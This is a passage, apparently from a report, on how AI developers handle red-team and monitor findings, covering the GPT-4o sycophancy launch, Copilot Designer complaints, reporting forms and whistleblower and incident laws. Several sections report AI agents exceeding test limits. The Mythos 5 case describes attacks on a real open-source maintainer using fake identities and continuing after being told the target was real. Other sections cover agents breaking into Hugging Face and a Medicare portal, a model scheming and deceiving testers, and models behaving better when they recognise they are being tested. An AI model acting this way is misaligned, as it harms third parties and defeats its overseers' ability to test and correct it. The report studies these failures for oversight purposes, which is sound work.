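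Confidentiality terms restrict what testers can say afterwards. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it warned them that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or remained confidential indefinitely. Companies have good reasons for these terms, since testers see unreleased products and may learn how to misuse them. But a tester bound by them may be unable to tell anyone that the company released a product with a fault still in it.

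Red-teamers do not decide on release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and company leaders decide. The leaders may see only a summary of what the testers found, much as NASA's administrators relied on their project teams' assessments. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. It argues that red-teaming without these steps is "merely a performative exercise".

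### The GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes with unusual frankness how the company released the update after some of its testers had expressed unease.

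OpenAI put updates through several checks. Staff ran automated tests and safety evaluations, and experienced model designers talked to the new version in what they called "vibe checks". For major models, OpenAI also used red-teamers. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

The designers who did the vibe checks may have had more influence than most monitors, but OpenAI overruled them this time. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, so the company launched it.

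That decision is easier to defend than it looks. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and the testers' unease was only one of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural problem, and that testers feel something is off with 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 40 bad ones and 285 sound ones, so about 12% of their objections would be right. Stopping every update they objected to would be worthwhile only if a bad launch did at least seven times as much damage as a needless delay.

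A bad launch could easily do that much damage when hundreds of millions of people use the product. But a manager who overruled the testers would be right in seven cases out of eight, and would probably do it again. A less disruptive option was to postpone the launch for a few days and ask the testers to work out what was bothering them.

OpenAI's favourable metrics were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it partly measured whether the model pleased users, which it had been trained to do. The testers' impressions were among the few signals without this bias, so they deserved more weight than one signal among hundreds.

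By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached every user, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had earlier set aside a warning from a few specialists, but it responded to feedback from many users within days.

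OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The sycophancy tests should detect the same fault if it recurs, but the promise to listen to testers matters more for faults that nobody has defined yet. That promise is also harder for outsiders to check, and OpenAI does not appear to have described a later launch that it stopped solely because testers were uneasy.

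In hindsight, the testers look more reliable than they may have been. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Unlike the GPT-4o testers, who had only a vague impression to report, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, had a specific fault and a collection of examples. He still spent three months trying to get the company to act. Jones was not assigned to red-teaming, but in his own research in early December 2023 he found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer.

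Jones described what followed in letters to Microsoft's board, politicians and regulators, which he sent together as *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024). Microsoft told him to report the fault to OpenAI himself, and he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, saying the fault was still not fixed and urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately. Jones deleted it. He says he never received the explanation his manager had promised.

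At the end of January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. In February he posted on an internal Microsoft channel for senior leaders, where the post received more than 70,000 views. He also met the managers responsible for Copilot Designer, so his warning had reached people with authority over the product. On 6 March he wrote to the board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and gave the board an archive of more than 200 images that concerned him.

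Jones's experience suggests that less persistent employees would not have got that far. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had an email address for concerns, which went to five employees. Jones received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. If so, an employee who only followed the official procedure would not have reached anyone who could change the software.

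Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed with parts of this account. Microsoft said it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI told reporters in January that it had investigated his original report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Both sides may be partly right if the filters were working as designed but let through images that Jones considered harmful.

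Jones was also reporting a fault that OpenAI already knew about. In October 2023 OpenAI had disclosed that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, in response to harmless requests. Jones found that Copilot Designer, which was already on sale, still did this, but the report gave the developers little new information. Jones could still argue that they had misjudged how serious the fault was, particularly for children, since Microsoft rated its Android app as suitable for everyone.

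After Jones went public, Microsoft blocked several of the requests he had complained about and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations, according to The Decoder (2024). Other problems remained, including violent scenes and images of copyrighted characters. Microsoft said it constantly monitors and adjusts its filters, so it might have made some of these changes anyway. But Jones had complained internally for three months before going public, so publicity is the more likely reason.

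The changes were also much smaller than Jones had asked for. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least add a warning and raise the age rating. Blocking particular requests is quick, but it leaves the model's tendencies unchanged and can stop people who make the same requests for innocent reasons.

### Findings that developers used

Some red-team findings have led to changes before release. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of an early DALL-E system found a type of wording that evaded its safeguards against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system. This is close to an ideal case because the developer describes both the finding and the fix, and says which came first.

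In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had given it, even for use within the company. Apollo gave this advice because the model schemed and deceived so often in its tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. Anthropic said it had found similar problems itself and had largely corrected them in the version it released.

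Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had tested, but Apollo's finding may have confirmed that decision rather than caused it. Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar problems, and the model was unfinished, so Anthropic would presumably have continued training it anyway. Apollo also used extreme scenarios and acknowledged that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. Even so, by publishing Apollo's advice, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to ask what had changed in the final version.

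Government testers' findings led to some of the clearest fixes that year. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had already released the product, so the findings did not affect the decision to launch.

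Anthropic described a broader repair the same month in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The government teams had found a general way around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one method. In both cases the developer had an engineering problem with a known solution and could fix it without withdrawing a product or delaying a launch. That may be why these findings got quicker results than Jones's demand that Microsoft withdraw Copilot Designer.

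### Anthropic's response to the July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI found much more serious behaviour in a model that Anthropic had already made available to selected partners. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which one of seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, the model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

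In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent left instructions on a public website that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not entirely independent. The share of runs is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

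The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them. AISI's security staff noticed suspicious network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledged that it had helped create the conditions for the behaviour. It had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters and, in some runs, given the model a faulty prompt that made the exercise seem impossible to solve by permitted means.

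AISI published its report on 4 August. In a statement that day, Anthropic said the incident showed the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The statement emphasised the testing rather than the model, but by the end of the month Anthropic was acknowledging problems with both.

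In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and then resumed them under new conditions. Testers should

- keep the test environment off the internet unless they have a specific reason not to;
- confirm that the exercise can be solved;
- tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do; and
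- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes too far.

The company also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect attempts to escape them. It attributed the behaviour partly to "motivated reasoning", meaning that a model may interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

These measures count as a change, since Anthropic altered both its testing plan and its training, but AISI's report was not the only cause. Five days before that report, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and it was responding to both disclosures. It had also begun its largest overhaul of training environments in April, before any of these tests became known. Anthropic said it was preparing similar practices for partners who already had Mythos 5, but it did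 not announce that it was withdrawing the model.

The new conditions for testers have a drawback. AISI discovered what Mythos 5 would do to real people because the internet connection was open. A simulated internet is much safer, but models may recognise it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They left OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra out of part of the analysis because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

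Experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues made it harder to blame the July incident on the test conditions alone. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run they sampled. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

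AISI and Anthropic shared their findings during the follow-up and agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts. Both published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's limits in nine runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". By then the company was no longer discussing the incident mainly as a problem with how tests are run.

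It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the fault. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, did not attack in AISI's simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it recognises more often that it may be under test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this recognition or better training explains the results. If recognition explains most of the improvement, repeating the test can't show that the repair worked.

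METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may provide a more independent view. AISI is giving it the transcripts of the July test. Anthropic agreed to an investigation of its own three incidents, lasting at least eight weeks, in which its employees may share confidential information with METR. It is hard to establish why a company acted as it did without questioning its staff, which an ordinary red-teamer does not get to do.

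### Releases after the July test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, five weeks after AISI detected the incident. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model before release, though it had given access to similar US organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

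US export restrictions may be a more ordinary explanation for this than punishment for an embarrassing report. The US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations while it worked with the government to expand access, according to the business journalist Paul Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI, which had found the most serious fault in Mythos 5, could not check its successor before partners began to use it, but had the model by the time of its October follow-up.

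OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in early September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and AISI published the finding on 28 September, more than three weeks later.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, and that customers would get the model with them on. AISI's result does not show whether OpenAI strengthened those filters in response. However, anyone deciding whether to use the model got the warning only after its release.

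### How long testers get

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR also noted in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

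OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation does save time. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test all occurred within four days, during a series of 122 runs that would have taken human red-teamers far longer. But AISI took until October, nearly three months after the test, to work out what the results meant. A developer that allows a week for testing may get many results without having enough time to understand them.

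Short tests are also likely to miss rare behaviour. The attack on the open-source project occurred in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If that were the true rate, a tester limited to ten runs would have about a 21% chance of seeing such an attack (1 − (42/43)¹⁰), and would need about 127 runs for a 95% chance. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but at any plausible rate, ten runs without an attack would be weak evidence of safety.

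Developers also need time after testing to act on what testers find. A developer who receives a finding two days before launch can block a particular request or add a filter, but can't retrain the model without delaying the launch. A deep-seated fault found before launch may therefore get only a superficial fix. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o but would presumably have needed much longer to correct the new one.

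### What developers count and what they publish

No developer appears to have published a full list of its red-team findings showing how many it fixed, accepted as tolerable or left open. The public figures cover only parts of the process.

| Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|
| More than 200 images that Shane Jones gave Microsoft's board | How many Microsoft considered faults |
| More than a dozen reports that AISI sent OpenAI in 2025 | How many led to a repair |
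| 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July 2026 test | Which ones the developers' later changes would prevent |
| Faults in over 10% of Anthropic's training environments in spring 2026 | How many faults its checks missed |

Anthropic's figure comes closest to a complete account, because the company says it reinstated those environments only after fixing them. But the environments are exercises for training its models, not red-teamers' findings. Triage also remained a problem even with automated monitors. Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

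Without full counts, people tend to judge red-teaming by the cases they have heard of, which are not typical. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might publish selected examples of findings that influenced its decisions, but these will naturally be successes. Employees like Jones go public when they believe the company has failed, and journalists are more interested in a warning if harm followed. Almost nobody has a reason to publicise a minor fault that a company knew about and did not fix.

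Suppose a developer receives 1,000 findings and fixes 400. Of the 600 it leaves open, 590 cause no visible harm and ten later cause a public incident. These counts and the chances of publication in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Findings | Chance that the public hears | Cases the public hears of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Left open, no visible harm | 590 | 1% | 6 |
| Left open, followed by an incident | 10 | 80% | 8 |

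Successes make up 59% of the 34 public cases and scandals 24%, compared with 40% and 1% of all findings. Quiet cases are most of the findings but less than a fifth of the public cases. A reader could therefore think that the developer fixed nearly everything, if they read only its announcements, or that it ignored its testers until something went wrong, if they read only the news.

The 590 open findings could include trivial complaints and dangerous faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Telling them apart would require the developer's severity ratings and its reasons for accepting each risk. Testers under a confidentiality agreement often can't disclose these even if they know them.

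## Report forms, outside channels and legal duties

When Shane Jones reported harmful images to Microsoft, he got no tracking number and no deadline for a reply. Researchers have designed standard forms that might have made his report harder to lose, and a legal duty might have obliged someone to answer it. California and the European Union already impose some duties of this kind, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. But the new American laws concern catastrophes, and most of what frontline monitors see is far less serious.

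### The flaw report, field by field

A flaw report is a structured account of a fault in an AI system, which someone inside or outside the developer sends to it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard version, borrowing from the way security researchers report software vulnerabilities. The table shows the report's main fields, filled in for a harmless fault in PatternPal, an imaginary chatbot that writes knitting patterns.

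| Field | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A name or pseudonym | Rater 4471 |
| Report number and status | A reference, and how far the developer has got | KN-32, received |
| System and version | The exact product | PatternPal 2.3 |
| Session | The conversation, so that the developer can find it in the logs | 8F2C |
| Times | When the fault occurred and when the reporter wrote | 4 March, 10:15 and 10:40 |
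| Context | Other software or hardware involved | Web browser, no add-ons |
| Description | What went wrong and how to reproduce it | Ask for an adult's jumper, then a child's. The stitch count halves, but the pattern still calls for 1,200 metres of yarn |
| Policy violated | The rule or expectation that the system broke | The help page promises that quantities change with size |
| Severity | How bad the result is | Low |
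| Prevalence | How often it happens | 17 of 20 attempts |
| Impact | Who suffers, and how | Knitters buy too much yarn |

An engineer can reproduce the fault from the description and use the version number to check whether a later release has fixed it. The policy field could help when a developer and a monitor disagree about whether something is a fault, as Tesla's engineers and labelers may have done over speeding. Longpre and colleagues count violations of implicit policies as flaws too, so a reporter doesn't have to find a written rule.

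Prevalence is especially useful for triage. If the fault appears in 17 of 20 attempts, the 95% range for its true rate is roughly 62% to 97%, so the developer knows it isn't a fluke. But 20 attempts at 30 seconds each take ten minutes, or $2.50 of unpaid work at the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. Many raters couldn't make the attempts anyway, because they see finished answers and can't put their own questions to the system. They also don't usually know which version they are rating.

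The developer knows the version, the session and the time, and could fill in those fields automatically. The rater would then only have to write the description and rate the severity. Uber's tags worked similarly, but operators could not easily add what they thought had gone wrong.

A longer form may be worth having even though it will put some people off. In the invented example at the start, monitors recorded half of the 60 anomalies they noticed and triage passed 30% of those, leaving nine. Suppose a fuller form cuts recording to 30% but lets triage recognise 60% of the real faults. About 11 would then get through (60 × 0.3 × 0.6). The fuller form gets more through whenever the two percentages multiply to more than 15%. A developer could measure both percentages by giving different forms to different groups of raters.

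Longpre and colleagues did not expect a form alone to be enough. They also want developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws, promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules, and support a shared centre that would send each report to every affected company. With that centre, people would not have to write to each company separately, as *FLARE-AI* describes them doing.

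### Buttons, bounties and incident databases

Most people who notice a chatbot's fault see a thumbs-down button rather than a form like this. The button takes a second to press and gives the developer many judgements. A knitter who pressed it would tell PatternPal's developer only that the answer was unwelcome, unless the button opened a comment box and somebody read the comment. A company can also misuse such ratings by training a model to please the people who press the buttons, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows.

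A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report faults. OpenAI opened one in April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. It excluded faults in what its models said because, it said, these were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly. Such faults can indeed be harder to fix. A company can repair a leaky login page in an afternoon, but it may have to retrain a model to reduce its tendency to flatter people. In August 2024 Anthropic went further and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many subjects.

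Bounties pay people for the time they spend writing reports, and they give the developer a reason to reply, since it owes the reporter a decision about money. But the developer decides in advance which faults it will pay for, so it is likely to hear more about dangers it already fears than about faults nobody has thought of. Bounties also usually exclude the developer's own staff, and a rater employed by a contractor may be unable to claim one without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

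Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database collect accounts of harm and near-harm, largely from news reports. Researchers can use them to find similar events at different companies, which the reports sent to any single developer would not show. But the editors have no authority over the systems involved, and they mostly learn of events that are already public.

| Channel | What the developer learns | Who decides whether it counts | Reply to the reporter |
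|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | That a user disliked an answer | The developer, usually in bulk | None |
| Bug bounty | A reproducible fault of a listed kind | The developer, under published rules | A decision on payment |
| Incident database | Nothing, unless its staff read the entry | Outside editors | Possibly publication |
| Flaw report | A reproducible fault of any kind | The developer's triage staff | Status updates, if the developer provides them |

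### Who may report without losing their job

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, includes the first American whistleblower rules written for AI developers. They apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

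Both terms are narrow. Under the definitions published by FindLaw, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This would include staff who test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. It leaves out nearly every frontline monitor described so far, including raters at GlobalLogic, contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily and outside red-teamers. Jones would probably have been excluded too, since testing the image generator was not his job.

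Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Illinois General Assembly considered a bill with a broader definition of "employee" that included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks. Even that definition would not have covered a rater who was assigned to score an answer's tone and happened to notice something dangerous.

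People who do qualify get substantial protection. According to the whistleblower section on FindLaw, a covered employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge considering a temporary order against the company must also weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees. Under such a rule, Appen would have needed strong evidence of the "business conditions" it cited when it dismissed Ed Stackhouse.

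SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company has to

- update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken; and
- share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any whom the report accuses.

These requirements come closer than anything else in the American laws to guaranteeing that a report reaches someone with authority. The monthly update is especially useful because a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is investigating or has lost the message. But the company is allowed to answer every month that it has decided to do nothing. The channel is also only for covered employees with concerns about catastrophic risks or violations of the act, so a developer could comply fully and still give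 a rater nowhere to report a dangerous dose.

Other employees in California have to rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects people who report lawbreaking, but a chatbot can give terrible medical advice without anyone breaking the law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's definition of a covered employee and its anonymous channel. An addition to the state's general Whistleblower Act may be more useful to monitors. It will forbid any employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing a violation of SB 315 in good faith. On its wording, the addition would stop a staffing firm from dismissing a rater who exposed a violation by the developer, but it would not stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm.

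The existing Illinois law also protects employees who report a serious danger to a supervisor at a company that has a contract with their employer. That seems to describe a rater who bypasses her manager and reports to the developer. However, the danger has to come from her own employer's activity, policy or practice, and a court would have to decide whether a fault in the developer's chatbot counts.

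New York's law for AI developers, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section. Monitors there may still be better protected than in California, because the state's general whistleblower law has covered individual independent contractors since 2022. That law protects reports of lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has the widest coverage. It covers employees, self-employed people, volunteers, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They are only required to open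 the channel to their own workers, so a rater employed by a contractor may need to go to the authorities instead. The report must also concern a breach of EU law, and a strange answer from an AI system usually doesn't breach it.

| Person | California | New York | Illinois from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee who handles catastrophic risks | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under the general law | Yes, under SB 315 | Yes, for breaches of EU law |
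| Developer's other employees | For lawbreaking | Yes, under the general law | For lawbreaking or serious danger | Yes, for breaches of EU law |
| Rater employed by a contractor | For lawbreaking, against the contractor | Against the contractor, for its own practices | Against the contractor | Yes, for breaches of EU law |
| Self-employed red-teamer | No | Probably | Probably not | Yes, for breaches of EU law |
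| Researcher with no contract | No | No | No | Probably not |

The general laws therefore protect more monitors than the AI-specific laws do. Neither kind helps much with an ordinary anomaly report, because a monitor who files one mainly needs someone to read it.

### What developers must tell governments

A company may also have to report a problem to the state, no matter who discovered it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

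The California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the state's reporting form to include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The list omits the model's version, how to reproduce the behaviour, how often it has happened and what the company has done about it. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. Cruise did not mention the dragging of a pedestrian even in a compulsory update, so an optional one would presumably be less likely to reveal such a fact.

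*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same four items but allows only 72 hours to report. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from the point of reasonable belief.

The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

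The American definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

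Applied to the kinds of events that monitors see, this leaves out almost everything.

| Event | Is it a critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| A rater sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose | No |
| A user follows the advice and falls ill | Probably not, unless a court sees the answer as loss of control |
| A model flatters millions of users | No |
| A model attacks a real software project during a test, without causing injury | Probably not, if it deceived only outsiders |
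| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring during ordinary work | Only if catastrophic risk rises materially |

The definition did not cover a much more alarming event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believed Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it.

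OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In Europe, the company filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A large company can have selfish reasons to favour rules that smaller rivals would find costly. Even so, a developer that reports more than the law requires gives regulators information they would not otherwise have received.

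A high threshold has some justification. If developers had to report every odd answer, the Office of Emergency Services would face the same flood of false alarms as a developer's own triage staff, with less technical knowledge to sort them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat incident triage as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and say the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A second tier, in which developers send the state a count of lesser incidents by type and keep the full reports for inspection, could help with both triage and information.

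All three states must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so monitors such as raters and outside red-teamers could use the state forms themselves. But officials "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, and filing a report does not release a contractor from a confidentiality agreement. New York and Illinois will also require developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but will not require anyone to read the messages.

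Illinois will go a little further from 2028, when large developers must hire independent auditors to check their compliance with their published safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit. An auditor could ask for a sample of the reports rejected at triage. The law does not require this, so whether it happens may depend on how auditors interpret their task.

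### Companies' own channels

Some developers set up reporting channels before any law required them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after reporters revealed that it had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic promised in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for handling severe risks, to give staff a way to anonymously report violations of the policy to a designated officer.

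Publishing the policy lets workers compare it with what happens in practice. But these channels were meant mainly for concerns about a company's conduct, such as a skipped safety test. An employee who has found a fault in a model needs to reach an engineer, and a compliance officer may not know which one to ask.

People may not use a reporting channel even when they have one. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample was small and unrelated to AI, and the 85% may include people who felt this way only once in their careers. Still, a developer should expect some silence even if its managers are no worse than those elsewhere.

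### Official figures and the breach in Australia

There appear to be no official figures for 2026, so nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports the new laws have produced. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports on 1 January 2027, but the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's attorney general must begin summarising covered employees' reports on the same date, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025). New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

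The summaries will contain anonymised totals, and the laws do not require them to record whether a report led a developer to change anything. A low total could mean that critical incidents are rare, that developers interpret the definition narrowly, or that employees are afraid to report.

The best-documented test of outside reporting in 2026 came from Australia, where none of these state laws applied. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

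| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

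The first delay was the 54 days it took OpenAI to detect the breach. OpenAI found it by searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which no team of human monitors could have done. Automatic log searching worked, but slowly. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because the periods in the American laws start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred.

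A deadline could have shortened the next 29 days. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done. But other attackers could have used the weakness before OpenAI told the agency about it, which is a good reason to send a short warning first and the details later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

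The American laws would probably not have helped Services Australia even if they had applied. The breach apparently injured nobody, so it would not have met the usual definition of a critical safety incident. Even when an incident does meet it, the developer normally has to tell a state agency, not the organisation that its model attacked.

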